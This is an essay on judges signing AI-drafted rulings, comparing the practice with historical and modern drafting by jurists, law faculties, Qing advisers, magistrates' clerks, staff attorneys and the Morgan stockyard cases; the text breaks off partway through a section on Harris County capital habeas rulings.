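# AI-Drafted Court Rulings and the Judges Who Sign Them

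## Who decides, who drafts and who signs a ruling

A court ruling is a judge's decision on a dispute, usually with written reasons, and it takes effect in the name of the judge who signs it. The signing judge is legally responsible for the ruling but often hasn't written it. Law clerks, staff attorneys and the parties' own lawyers have long prepared draft rulings, which are proposed decisions that give an outcome and reasons and are ready to sign. In the last few years, some judges have begun using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write these drafts. Judges disagree about how much of the work they can hand over before the decision stops being theirs. This matters most in courts where judges and staff spend only a few minutes on each case.

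### From an unpaid card to a judgment

When a credit card holder stops paying, the bank may write the balance off as a loss and sell the debt to a company that buys old debts in bulk. That company may then sue her. In Los Angeles, which has the largest trial court in the United States, the company files a complaint that gives her name and last known address, the balance at write-off and the date of her last payment. She may answer it, but defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases there, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). If she doesn't, the company asks for a default judgment, which is a judgment for the claimant because the defendant did not respond.

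Even though she has not responded, California law requires the company to produce a contract or card statement showing that she agreed to the debt. It must also provide a sworn declaration, from someone who knows the business records, that supports the balance, the address and the date of last payment. The company must trace every owner of the debt since the bank sold it, ask for no more than the complaint claimed, and have sued within four years of the last payment. The papers average about 55 pages, some of them scanned images. A research attorney, a lawyer on the court's staff, checks them in about four minutes. Worledge and colleagues estimated that time from the weekly number of requests and the attorney hours available. A judge then grants or refuses the request. A judgment against her can lead to deductions from her wages.

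Suppose she last paid in January 2021 and the company sued in June 2025. The claim is five months too late, but nobody on her side will point that out. The result depends on whether someone at the court finds the date of her last payment in 55 pages and compares it with the date the company sued.

Producing a ruling involves reading the file, choosing the outcome, writing the reasons and signing. In the debt case, a research attorney does much of the reading for the judge. That reading largely determines the outcome, because once the attorney notices the date, the law leaves little choice. If the attorney misses it, the judge who signs may never learn that there was anything to decide. The written reasons would have mattered much more if the cardholder had answered and said, for instance, that she had already paid, because the judge would have had to weigh her account against the company's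 records and explain which to believe.

### What the reasons are for

Writing the reasons looks like the easiest of the four acts to hand over, so their purpose needs to be clear. In *R. v. R.E.M.* (2008), a criminal appeal, the Supreme Court of Canada named three functions: reasons tell the parties why the case came out as it did, make the judge answerable to the public, and let a higher court check the work. If the ruling wrongly dates the cardholder's last payment to 2022, she can take the right date to a higher court, but if it gives only a sum of money, she has to guess where the mistake lies.

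English courts treat a judge's failure to give reasons as a fault in itself. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the buyers of a flat sued a valuer whose report they had relied on. The experts disagreed, and the trial judge preferred the valuer's experts without explaining why. Both sides agreed that the evidence allowed that result, but the Court of Appeal set the judgment aside and ordered a new trial, as the case note *A Duty to give Reasons?* (2000) recounts.

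According to New Law Journal's summary, Lord Justice Henry gave two grounds for requiring judges to explain their decisions. Fairness requires that the parties know why they won or lost, and having to give reasons concentrates the judge's mind, so the decision is more likely to rest on the evidence. The same court repeated the point about concentration in *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), in a passage that Legal Action Group quotes, and added that the parties and the public will not accept decisions that come without reasons.

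Reasons also commit the judge to an argument. Sherwin, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, observes that modern judges openly admit that they make law for future cases when they explain a decision, sometimes by stating principles that decide later cases. Reasons also bind the judge on a smaller scale, even when the ruling sets no precedent. A judge who writes that the cardholder wins because the company sued more than four years after her last payment has to reject the next late claim too, or explain how it differs.

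The text of a ruling can serve most of these purposes whoever wrote it. A losing party can learn why she lost, and an appeal court can find the error, from reasons written by a clerk or a machine, provided that they are the reasons on which the judge acted. But writing reasons concentrates the mind of the person who writes them. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that the outcome seemed right until they tried to justify it on paper, and then they changed it. A judge who receives finished reasons loses that test or has to replace it, perhaps by reading slowly and suspiciously. How well reading can replace writing is an empirical question, which the English judges answered from experience without measuring anything.

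### How an AI system produces a draft ruling

The first step is to convert the filings into text. Many arrive as images of paper documents, which optical character recognition software turns into searchable words and tables.

The system must then retrieve the few passages that bear on the question. A common method is to convert the question and each page into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The tool that Worledge and colleagues built for default judgments in Los Angeles retrieves either four or ten pages for each question. If a system also has to supply law, it runs a similar search over a database of statutes and past cases.

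In the last step, generation, a language model receives the question, the retrieved passages and some instructions, and produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. If the instructions ask for a ruling, the output is laid out like one, with parties, history, findings, law and an outcome. The stated reasons may not have led to the outcome, even though they will usually read as if they did. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' explanations did not always match how the models had reached their answers.

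Hallucinations, or invented content such as citations to nonexistent cases, arise mainly at the generation step. If the search missed the page with the cardholder's last payment, the model may make up a plausible date, and it can make up a precedent in the same way. Retrieval makes hallucinations less common but does not eliminate them. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which draw on databases of real cases, still made mistakes in between 17% and 33% of queries in a 2024 test at Stanford University. Both companies replied that their tools have improved significantly since then, so the figures may not reflect current error rates, but they are evidence that mistakes persist even with retrieval.

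One safeguard is to make the model select its quotations before it writes. In the Los Angeles tool, ordinary software then searches the original filing for each quotation and discards any it cannot find. This removes invented quotations, but it does not catch a scanned "2021" that the recognition software misread as "2024", or a genuine quotation that does not support the conclusion drawn from it.

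Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in San Antonio, describes in *Judging AI* (2025) how an AI draft can go wrong without inventing anything. He had tried a challenge to a Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He waited until his own ruling on the free-speech claims was public, then asked an AI tool for a legal opinion on one of them, a challenge to limits on paid canvassing around mail-in ballots. The tool produced 1,685 document summaries and then a 12-page answer, of which two or three pages were relevant. The answer discussed other parts of the election law and parties who had already left the case, and it addressed only in general terms whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue over this restriction.

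Like Rodriguez, the tool chose strict scrutiny, the most demanding legal test for laws that limit speech. He suspects that it did so because the plaintiffs, who argued for that test, had filed more briefs than the defendants, but he did not test this by, say, removing some of the briefs. If he is right, the draft reached a correct answer for a reason that no judge could defend, and neither checking its citations nor comparing its result with his own would have exposed the fault.

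His second attempt went much better. He asked for facts only, named the parties he wanted covered, and got ten pages with specific and accurate examples, such as a group that had cancelled its candidate forums. Both attempts used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the stray pages in the first answer are weak evidence of what current systems would produce. The wording of the second request matters more. Rodriguez asked for conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited the plaintiff organizations' free speech", although whether it had done so was in dispute at the trial. He acknowledges that he had to build some of his own judgments into the request, which he could do because he had already decided the case.

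### Three arrangements that go by the name of drafting

That second request is a small example of a judge deciding and AI then writing. In *Judging AI* this was purely an experiment, and Rodriguez wrote that he "did not (and will not currently)" use AI to draft orders that he would file. By April 2026 his practice had changed. He told Wu, a *Washington Post* reporter, that in areas of law he knows particularly well he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided the case. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, described the same sequence, and Patterson compared the benefit to not having to start from scratch. Rodriguez's election ruling took ten months, and he said in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that it might have taken two with an AI draft and proper checking.

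Judges already have law clerks draft rulings. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, said in ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* that most judges discuss each issue with a clerk, so that the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule, and then go over the draft very carefully, often rewriting much of it. Discussing each issue matters because a ruling contains many smaller decisions, about which witness to believe, which legal test applies and which facts count. A judge who has made all of these decisions delegates very little by having someone else write them up. But if the judge has decided only that the plaintiff wins, the drafter, human or AI, has to settle the rest, and the draft may contain findings that nobody at the court made.

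It is also unclear whether writing up a decision is part of judging. Rodriguez said in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that he does not use AI for "adjudicative tasks", which fits his later account only if adjudication ends once the judge has picked the outcome. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana, who helped write guidelines on AI for judges, sees no problem with AI that proofreads or edits a judge's own draft. But he told the ABA Journal that decision-making is different, because people want a human being "struggling through the difficulties of a case". Writing the reasons falls somewhere between editing and deciding, and if the English judges were right about concentration, it involves some of that struggle.

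AI can also propose an outcome, with reasons, before the judge decides. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* describes a possible example in Los Angeles, where the Superior Court is testing a tool from Learned Hand. A 2020 California law lets prisoners challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Two senior judges told colleagues at a lunch that the tool could generate tentative decisions on these petitions for a judge to consider, according to one judge who was there. The court says its contract permits this use but that it has not begun. The judge who described the lunch feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Psychologists call this influence of a first answer on later judgment "anchoring", and Rodriguez gives the same warning about AI drafts in his article.

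It is hard to tell from outside whether a judge reached a decision before or after AI drafted the ruling. A court official told CalMatters that six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys use the Learned Hand tool for tasks that include "drafting tentative rulings", and Bloomberg Government reports that Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard in San Diego uses AI for initial drafts of orders. Both descriptions would be true whether or not the judge had already decided. Even a higher court may be unsure. In a February 2026 opinion on the Texas election law, Judge Edith Jones of the federal appeals court above Rodriguez noted that he had spoken to the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI on a case of that kind. She said it was uncertain whether this was the case before her, and warned against any public impression that judges outsource their judgment. Zeller's *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates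 Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* objects that the newspaper had made clear that the ruling came before the AI test. Zeller is a lawyer at a company that sells AI security, but the newspaper's account, which eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026) also quotes, supports him on this point. Jones could have learned the sequence from the article but not from the ruling itself.

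In another arrangement, AI checks individual legal requirements but does not write the ruling. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* describes a Los Angeles tool that reviews default-judgment cases for legal errors before the court enters judgment. In the cardholder's case, such a tool would answer questions such as whether the company sued in time, and show the lines in the file that support each answer. The court's staff and the judge would still have to combine the answers and decide the case. This leaves more of the judging to people, although a judge who accepts every answer without reading it in effect accepts the outcome they lead to.

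Under any of these arrangements, the cardholder receives a judgment signed by a judge. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Sheppard* (2002), reproduced in a filing before Quebec's energy regulator (Régie de l'énergie, 2022), that delivering reasoned decisions is inherent in a judge's role and part of the judge's accountability for the office. But a judge can deliver reasons that someone else wrote, and many do. What must the judge have done for the ruling to be their own? Perhaps it is enough that the judge chose the outcome before seeing the draft, read the file as well as the draft, could defend the reasons aloud if the losing party asked, or would have refused to sign if the draft had been wrong.

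## Lay judges who pronounced rulings written by learned drafters

Long before AI, courts had to work out how much a judge could leave to someone else, because many judges knew little law. Lay adjudicators, who had the power to judge but no professional legal training, needed a trained jurist to explain what the law required, and the jurist often supplied the whole answer. Medieval Italian cities, the German lands, Qing China and the magistrates' courts of England each divided the work differently. These arrangements can be compared by whether the person who gave judgment knew the case and could reject the jurist's answer, whether the parties knew where the answer came from, and who suffered if it was wrong.

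### Opinions from jurists in Italian cities

In many medieval Italian cities, a chief magistrate called the podestà ran the courts for a fixed term. When his term ended, he faced an audit in which he answered for his own conduct and his staff's. Once lords took control of the cities, he also had to satisfy the lord who appointed him, whose orders could conflict with local law.

A judge in this position could ask a jurist for an opinion, called a *consilium sapientis* or "counsel of a wise man", and base the judgment on it. The opinion supplied legal knowledge the judge might lack, and it presumably gave him something to show the auditors. In Piacenza, a statute of 1323 gave the local college of jurists a monopoly over the administration of justice and tied that monopoly to the *consilium sapientis*. The college held the real judicial power when Azzone Visconti, the lord of Milan, took the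 city in 1336, so a judge there probably had little room to reject its opinion.

In the Lombard cities that Venice ruled, the podestà's court sat alongside the cities' own benches. *Tra privilegi e parti prese* (Sandonà, 2025), a study of how local legal autonomy fared under Venetian government, describes the consilium sapientis as a contested practice there. The right to supply these opinions was worth contesting because a city whose jurists wrote them would have kept much of the power to judge, even with a Venetian governor presiding.

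### German courts that sent the file away

German courts sent the whole case file to outside jurists, a practice historians call *Aktenversendung*, or dispatch of the files. It was part of the written procedure that courts had adopted from Roman and church law. *Transmissio actorum* (Žepič 2022) traces how the practice developed in the Austrian hereditary lands. In most German territories, according to *In dubio pro amico* (Falk 2000), courts left the judgment in civil and criminal cases to a university law faculty or to a *Schöffenstuhl*, a standing panel whose members were by then trained jurists too.

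The *Carolina*, the criminal code that Emperor Charles V issued in 1532, gave the practice a statutory basis by requiring any court that was unsure of the law to send the file to a higher court or a law faculty for an authoritative decision. Increasingly, the real hearing in a criminal case took place before the public day of judgment, in front of a learned judge and two assessors. The public day, in theory the culmination of the case, became a ceremony.

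The law faculties that drafted judgments for courts also sold opinions to private clients, and a faculty that had advised one party was not allowed to judge the case afterwards. Legal writers therefore urged judges to summon the parties before sending off a civil case and ask which faculties they had consulted. Each party could strike out up to three faculties without giving a reason, and more with good grounds. The court then chose among the rest and sent the papers, ideally with an instruction to return them unopened if the faculty had written for either side. The professors read the file and drafted a judgment, on which the court based its own. Jurists agreed that using a draft from a faculty a party had struck out was a serious error, but they disagreed about whether it made the judgment void or only open to challenge.

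The faculties did this work in bulk. Jena produced 709 opinions and judgments in civil matters in 1675, and an average of 852 a year between 1744 and 1750. The University of Greifswald's *Spruchakten (Verdict Files) of the Faculty of Law* reports about 11,000 surviving requests and answers there, dating from 1580 to 1871. Courts sent some cases out several times, since many courts asked for rulings on evidence and procedure as well as the final judgment. In one prosecution for killing an infant, the Leipzig panel gave five decisions and the Wittenberg panel gave a sixth.

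The professors worked only from the court's file and never saw a witness. The parties often received no reasons for the judgment. *Case Law in Germany* explains that German courts kept their reasons secret until the eighteenth century, and that the law in some areas forbade courts to publish them. The fear was that the loser would use the reasons to attack the judgment. Laws requiring courts to give litigants reasons arrived only around 1800. Before then, a party who knew which faculty had written the judgment, or guessed it from the court's habits, might still not know why she had lost.

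Judges had another reason to send files away. Wolfgang Adam Lauterbach, a law professor in Tübingen, wrote in 1654 that a judge who followed an opinion in good faith was in principle not responsible for its legal errors. This protection covered only opinions the court had obtained through a proper dispatch. A judge who relied on an opinion bought by a party remained responsible, because experience showed that such opinions were mostly untrustworthy. Critics later complained that lazy judges, and judges afraid of responsibility, sent off many files needlessly. Nobody seems to have counted the needless dispatches, but Lauterbach's rule would have encouraged them, because dispatching a hard case let a judge avoid the risk of deciding it alone.

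In the first half of the nineteenth century, liberal reformers wanted to keep the practice because they distrusted judges who depended on the government. Sartorius, a professor in Zurich, argued in 1840 that the faculties were often more impartial than the courts, since they were independent of the justice ministries, did not know the parties and had a scholarly reputation to protect. But by then the practice was declining rapidly. Territories had appointed more professional judges, who needed less outside help, and Brandenburg-Prussia had already banned or severely restricted dispatch in the eighteenth century.

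### An inheritance that one faculty decided both ways

One case that Falk retells shows how dispatch could work. Near the end of the eighteenth century, six brothers inherited an estate held under feudal law. One of them took the land and paid each of the others 4,000 thalers. They agreed that if any brother died without "heirs of the body", his heirs would pay the money back to the surviving brothers. Many years later one died and left three children, all born outside marriage. Their father had persuaded the territorial ruler to declare them legitimate, which in principle gave them the same rights as children born in marriage. But feudal law was especially harsh towards such children, so one could argue that they still did not count as heirs of the body.

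Before suing, the surviving brothers bought an opinion from a law faculty. It followed the traditional form, setting out all the reasons against the author's preferred outcome and then rebutting them one by one. The faculty concluded that the children were not heirs of the body and that the brothers could expect to win.

The local court disagreed and dismissed the claim. The brothers asked for a review, and the court sent the file for decision to a law faculty, which happened to be the one that had written their opinion. The brothers had never told the court or the children about that opinion, so nobody had excluded the faculty. The professors already had the opposing arguments in front of them, and this time they ruled against the brothers and upheld the dismissal.

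Johann Adam Seuffert, a professor in Würzburg who later published an account of the case, compared the two documents. He found the legal argument almost unchanged, except that the reasons for doubt and the reasons for the decision had swapped places. The faculty had reversed its view of the law on the same facts. A difference in the facts could otherwise have explained the change of result, because opinions for private clients took the client's version of the facts as true.

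The brothers produced their old opinion and complained that the faculty should never have judged the case. The court sent the file out again, this time to Würzburg, where Seuffert sat on the panel. The brothers were right under the ordinary rule, but the Würzburg professors rejected their complaint. They reasoned that a lawyer might favour a former client, but an impartial faculty would stick to its earlier opinion only out of conviction, and this one had proved its honesty by ruling against the people who had paid it. The brothers' defeat was final, and Seuffert left the other faculty's name out of his account.

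Würzburg's argument that the second answer showed the professors were honest is weaker than it looks, because it leaves open what the first answer showed. Seuffert did not raise this question, but Falk does, and he has grounds for suspicion. A clear majority of the printed opinions for private clients favoured the client, and a handbook of 1756 warned that the faculties decided doubtful questions in favour of whoever was asking.

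The case also casts doubt on whether a judge can check a draft by reading its reasons. Both documents were competent and contained nearly the same arguments, so a lay judge would probably have found either one convincing. The traditional form at least set out the opposing arguments, so a judge able to weigh them could have disagreed with the conclusion. But it gave little help to a judge who had sent the file away because he could not weigh them.

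### The private advisers of Qing magistrates

Under the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911, the local magistrate was both governor and judge, and his education was mainly in the Confucian classics. He relied on private legal advisers with specialist training. Chen (2012), in *Legal Specialists and Judicial Administration in Late Imperial China, 1651-1912*, estimates that about 3,000 of them worked in any year between roughly 1711 and 1911, or nearly two for each of some 1,650 local governments. Chen's total of 30,000 advisers for the whole period would mean an average career of about 20 years.

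The historian Chen calls these advisers the "de facto judges" in probably most local governments. Magistrates did not necessarily accept everything their advisers proposed, since they held the office and could in principle overrule a private adviser. But a magistrate who doubted the advice would have needed some legal knowledge of his own, or a second adviser, to know whether he was right.

The advisers were also hard to identify. Chen (2024) reports in *Concretising the Legal Professional Community in Late Imperial China, c. 1700–1900* that surviving records mention only a small share of legal specialists, because scholars and officials created most of them and chose whom to include. Someone looking for the author of a Qing ruling today may find only the magistrate, whereas a party before a German court could exclude a faculty by name.

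### The clerk in the justices' room

English lay magistrates have usually sat with a clerk who knows the law. When Astor (1984) studied the arrangement in *The role of the clerk in Magistrates' Courts*, England and Wales had about 15,000 lay magistrates and only 50 to 60 legally qualified ones. Most lay magistrates sat for a day or half a day every week or two. The clerk sat close to them in court, advised them on law and procedure, managed the case lists and did most of their training. The magistrates heard the witnesses and announced the decision themselves, so the argument in England was about what the clerk did when the magistrates withdrew to decide in private.

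In August 1923 a motorcyclist named McCarthy collided with another motorcycle, and the police prosecuted him for dangerous driving. The other rider, Whitworth, was claiming damages from McCarthy through a firm of solicitors in Hastings, and the deputy clerk at the trial was a partner in that firm. Such conflicts of interest were an obvious risk because most clerks were local solicitors who did the job part-time. Even in 1939, 732 of the 822 clerks were part-time, according to an official inquiry that Astor recounts.

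When the justices withdrew, the deputy clerk went with them "in the usual way" and took his notes of the evidence. They convicted McCarthy and fined him £10. They later swore that they had reached their decision without consulting the clerk, who had carefully avoided mentioning the case. The King's Bench Division of the High Court believed them but still quashed the conviction. In *The King v. Sussex Justices* (1924), Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, said that justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". Mr Justice Lush added that it did not matter whether the clerk had given advice. His firm's interest meant he could not give impartial advice, so he should not have been in the room.

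People quote Hewart's line for much more than the case decided. The judges objected only to this clerk, whose firm had a client with a stake in the result, and not to clerks joining the justices in private. But under their reasoning, a ruling could fail because of the drafter's or adviser's position, even if the person with the power to judge had decided alone.

The wider objection came in 1952, in *R v East Kerrier Justices*. The clerk had gone out with the justices, then returned to the courtroom and collected a note of the defendant's previous conviction from a police officer. The justices had already decided to convict, but the High Court quashed the conviction because of how the clerk's actions looked. Lord Goddard, by then Lord Chief Justice, added a general warning that was not necessary to the result. He said that the justices had to make the decision themselves, and that if a clerk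 routinely withdrew with them, people would think he influenced it. They could send for him if they needed advice on the law.

Clerks thought this unworkable, Astor reports, because lay justices often could not tell when a question of law arose. One clerk said that while he was out of the room, a bench had made an order it had no power to make. The justices in another court got round the ruling by always calling their clerk in after a short wait. Goddard partly accepted the difficulty in a case the following year, when he allowed a clerk to stay after giving legal advice because law and fact are often hard to separate. Later in 1953, though, he quashed a conviction because the clerk had gone out with the justices when they had only facts to consider. He threatened to report to the Lord Chancellor any justices who ignored his directions. The LCCSA's *R v Birmingham Magistrates' Court, ex parte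 Ahmed* (1994) summarises an even stricter ruling from that year, which held that clerks should not join justices who had withdrawn to consider their decision.

In *R v Lower Munslow Justices* (1950), Goddard also considered the position of a clerk who had acted years earlier in the sale of the disputed property. Goddard saw nothing wrong in the clerk's knowing about the sale, provided that he kept the information from the justices until they had decided. If he had told them, he would have been giving evidence that the parties could not hear or challenge.

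Current English law puts less weight on where the adviser is and more on what the parties are told about the advice. Under *The Criminal Procedure Rules*, the clerk, now called a justices' legal adviser, must give the justices any legal advice they need whether or not they ask for it, which addresses the complaint that lay people do not know when to ask. The adviser may go to them outside the courtroom if necessary, but must then tell the parties, if present, what the advice was. The parties must also have a chance to respond. The adviser must help the justices formulate and record their reasons where necessary, but may not announce the verdict or sentence. A lawyer may therefore help write a ruling after lay people have decided the case, much as some judges today say they use AI.

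### Four answers compared

The table treats whoever gave judgment as the signing judge, and the jurist, faculty, adviser or clerk as the drafter, although the English clerk often only advised.

| | Did the signing judge read the file? | Could the signing judge refuse the draft or advice? | Did the parties know who supplied it? | Who paid for an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian cities | Uncertain | Hardly, in Piacenza, where the jurists had a monopoly | Probably, where a statute named the college of jurists | The podestà risked trouble at his audit |
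| German lands | The court compiled the file, but the faculty decided from it | Rarely, because the court had handed over the decision | Often, and each side could strike out three faculties | Mainly the losing party, since a judge who followed the draft in good faith was not liable |
| Qing China | Uncertain | In principle, because the magistrate held the office | Uncertain, and few advisers appear in the records | In principle the magistrate, as the responsible official |
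| English lay justices | They heard the witnesses in person | Yes, and the decision had to be theirs | They saw the clerk in court, and must now hear about private advice | The defendant, unless a higher court quashed the conviction |

Except in England, the signing judge could do little to check the drafter's work. The German rules were meant to secure a good draft by controlling who wrote it. They let the parties strike out faculties and banned judging for a former client. English justices needed such rules less because they had watched the witnesses and could form their own view of the facts, but they depended on the clerk for the law.

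### What carries over to an AI drafter

Like the German faculty, an AI system has only the case file to work from. If a page is missing or the court has copied a date wrongly, neither can ask the witness. The inheritance case also has a modern counterpart, since a language model can write a respectable argument for either side of a doubtful question, and a leading request like Rodriguez's may affect which side it supports. A judge deciding how far to trust a draft's conclusion could borrow the professors' traditional form and ask for the best case against it.

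Goddard's point about the clerk's private knowledge applies to AI drafts with little change. If a draft in the Los Angeles debt case gives 2022 as the year of the last payment, and that date appears nowhere in the papers, the judge has received evidence that the cardholder never had a chance to dispute. It makes no difference to the cardholder whether the system invented the date or took it from another source.

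Other safeguards depended on the drafter being an identifiable person or institution. A German litigant could strike out Jena or Halle and knew roughly what that meant. The faculties wanted to protect their reputations, and they could lose work. Falk suggests that some courts took their files elsewhere because unwelcome decisions or delays annoyed them. A court can also drop a software supplier, but a litigant who wanted to object to an AI drafter would need to know which model and version the court had used and what instructions the model had received. An AI system has no career to lose and no client in Whitworth's position, although the company that sells it may have its own interests. A court can at least keep the AI's drafts, as the German faculties kept theirs. Lück, a historian who has worked on the faculties' drafts, describes the thousands that survive as a unique source.

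The learned drafters usually knew more law than the lay judges who pronounced their rulings, so it made sense for the judges to defer to them. An AI system may draw on more cases than any judge remembers, but it sometimes makes cases up. Most judges who now receive AI drafts are trained lawyers, who can look up a citation or reject a legal argument as a village court in Saxony could not. Deferring to the drafter's expertise is therefore a much weaker excuse for them, unless they have too little time to use their training.

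The English duty to tell the parties about private advice would be fairly easy to adapt. A court could show both sides what the AI system had proposed and let them answer before the judge signs. But the English rule covers only parties who are present, and most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never respond.

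## Clerks, magistrate judges and lawyers who draft for judges today

Judges today let other people draft rulings mainly to save time, which was not the main reason in the village courts of Saxony. The drafter may be the judge's assistant, a more junior judge, a court official or the winning party's lawyer. These arrangements differ in how well the signing judge knows the drafter and in whether the losing party can challenge the draft before it becomes a ruling.

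### Who writes the draft, and who can object to it

An American judge usually has a few law clerks, many of them recent graduates who stay for a year or two. A clerk reads the file, researches the law and writes a draft, which the judge then edits. The parties never see the draft, so until an appeal the only check is the judge's own reading. That check can work well because the judge and clerk work together on the same cases and can argue about them. Shira Scheindlin describes this arrangement at its best in her account of judges who talk through each issue with a clerk.

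Central staff attorneys work for a whole court rather than for one judge. They often take the cases that look routine and send the judges a memorandum with a proposed ruling. The research attorneys who check debt papers in Los Angeles do similar work. A judge may hardly know the person who wrote the memorandum and may never have discussed the case with them. Staff attorneys who sort the cases also influence how closely a judge reads each one, since a file marked simple will probably get less attention than one marked difficult.

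Magistrate judges draft more openly. Federal district judges appoint them for fixed terms and can ask one to hear a matter and recommend a ruling. Under 28 U.S.C. 636(b)(1), both sides receive the recommendation and have 14 days to object. The district judge must then decide the disputed parts de novo, meaning afresh and without deference to the magistrate judge. The district judge may take more evidence but doesn't have to, and so can decide from the transcript whether a witness lied, even though only the magistrate judge watched the witness speak.

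The statute does not require the district judge to review afresh the parts of a recommendation that nobody disputes. The safeguard therefore depends on a party reading the recommendation and objecting to it. Like the English rule on private advice, it does little for a party who does not take part.

At the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, permanent staff called registry lawyers help judges reject hopeless applications. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a single judge can reject an application that needs no further examination, and a registry lawyer prepares the case. The judge cannot handle applications against the country for which he or she was elected, a rule that guards against national bias. As a result, the judge may know little of the law involved and may be unable to read the language of the file, so he or she relies heavily on the registry lawyer's account.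 A judge who has doubts must pass the application to a larger panel, because a single judge can only reject. If the judge wrongly accepts a proposal to reject, the applicant cannot appeal.

Many American judges also ask the winning lawyer to write the order, or ask both sides for proposed findings and choose between them. The lawyer knows the file well, and the client pays for the work. But the lawyer represents one side, and the German courts that refused judgments from a law faculty that had advised one side would have refused this draft too. The opponent can usually object, though, and the judge knows whose interests the draft serves.

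### The Secretary and the stockyards

Much of the American law on what a signer must do comes from a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In June 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture signed an order setting the maximum fees that market agencies there could charge for buying and selling livestock. An examiner had taken the testimony, and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument. According to its text, the order followed careful consideration of the entire record. The agencies brought fifty suits against it, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence or considered their arguments and briefs, and that he knew about the case only from talking to his own staff without the agencies present.

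The government's lawyers answered that the law should presume officials to be conscientious, and that it was enough for them to take full legal responsibility for their decisions. They warned that administrative tribunals might stop functioning if parties could attack an order by alleging that the signer had not thought about it enough. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." The Secretary's own recital that he had done so could not settle the question, because an official could then satisfy the statute just by saying he had. The Court sent the case back so that the agencies could try to prove their claim.

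He reasoned that courts treated the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive because they assumed that the Secretary had looked at the evidence and conscientiously reached his conclusions from it. If the Secretary had signed without looking at the evidence, courts had no reason to defer to his findings.

Hughes still allowed the deciding officer a lot of help. An examiner could take the evidence, competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, and the parties could argue in writing. But the officer had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified the decision. Hughes did not object to delegation as such. If the official who heard the argument had also made the order, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could give him that job. Hughes objected because that official took no responsibility for the order. The Secretary took responsibility for it but, according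 to the agencies, had heard nothing.

Hughes was interpreting the words "full hearing" in a statute about stockyards, and the official who signed the order was the Secretary of Agriculture. A judge's duty comes from other law. But Hughes called the Secretary's duty "akin to that of a judge", and it would be strange to ask less of an actual judge.

*Morgan v. United States* (1937) bears on how much the signer must read. When the case returned to the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, the government denied the agencies' allegation and the judges heard evidence. The court found that the Secretary had read parts of the transcript and had heard "not with his ears but by reading". It concluded that the agencies had failed to prove their claim.

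The agencies appealed again and won on a different ground. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court held the order void because the agencies had never had a proper chance to learn what the government claimed against them and to answer it. The Secretary had sampled the testimony and accepted findings that his subordinates had drafted, but the Court did not void the order for that reason. The parties could identify the lack of a proper hearing without knowing how the Secretary had reached his decision. A magistrate judge's recommendation avoids this problem because both sides receive the draft and can reply. The parties can't reply to a clerk's confidential draft, although a clerk is supposed to be neutral, whereas the Secretary's staff had been pressing one side of the case.

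The same dispute reached the justices for a fourth time in 1941. The trial court was holding more than half a million dollars in disputed fees, and the Secretary had issued new findings to decide who should get the money. This time the agencies had questioned him in person about how he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages and thousands more of exhibits, and how he had consulted his staff. They stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum in which one of his officials, after reading the proposed order, had urged points in the agencies' favour.

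In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Secretary of Agriculture's order and said he should not have been questioned about how he reached it. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary had handled the enormous record much as judges handle theirs. He said that questioning a judge this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and that the Secretary deserved the same protection.

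Without the bar on questioning judges about their decisions, judges would spend their time testifying about old rulings, because almost every case has a loser and many losers would like to cross-examine the judge. Some judges would start to decide with that testimony in mind. But the two *Morgan* rules are hard to reconcile. A party has a right to a decision from someone who has considered the evidence, but may not ask the only person who knows whether that happened. In effect, this revived the government's 1936 argument as a rule of evidence. The law presumes that the signer considered the case, though it does not accept the signature as proof, and it bars the most direct way of showing otherwise.

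The remaining evidence is what the signer says and what the paperwork shows. Relying on what signers say favors those who stay silent. Rodriguez was criticized in a footnote after speaking openly about his AI test, but a judge who signs AI drafts unread and never mentions it gives the losing party no statement to cite. Paperwork is more useful, particularly when someone collects enough of it to see a pattern.

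### What the files in Harris County showed

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has produced a disproportionate share of American executions in recent decades. In *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, Steiker, Marcus and Posel examined how the county's judges handled death row prisoners' challenges to their convictions or sentences after trial. These challenges often depend on facts that never came out at trial. For example, a prisoner may say that his lawyer failed to investigate his childhood, and the lawyer may swear that he did investigate it.

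Texas has had a special procedure for such cases since 1995. Both sides must file proposed findings of fact and conclusions of law for the judge to consider, and the judge then makes written findings. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals makes the final decision, but it defers almost totally to the trial judge's findings of historical fact. Federal courts also defer to those findings, so the trial judge may be the only judge who examines the disputed facts independently.

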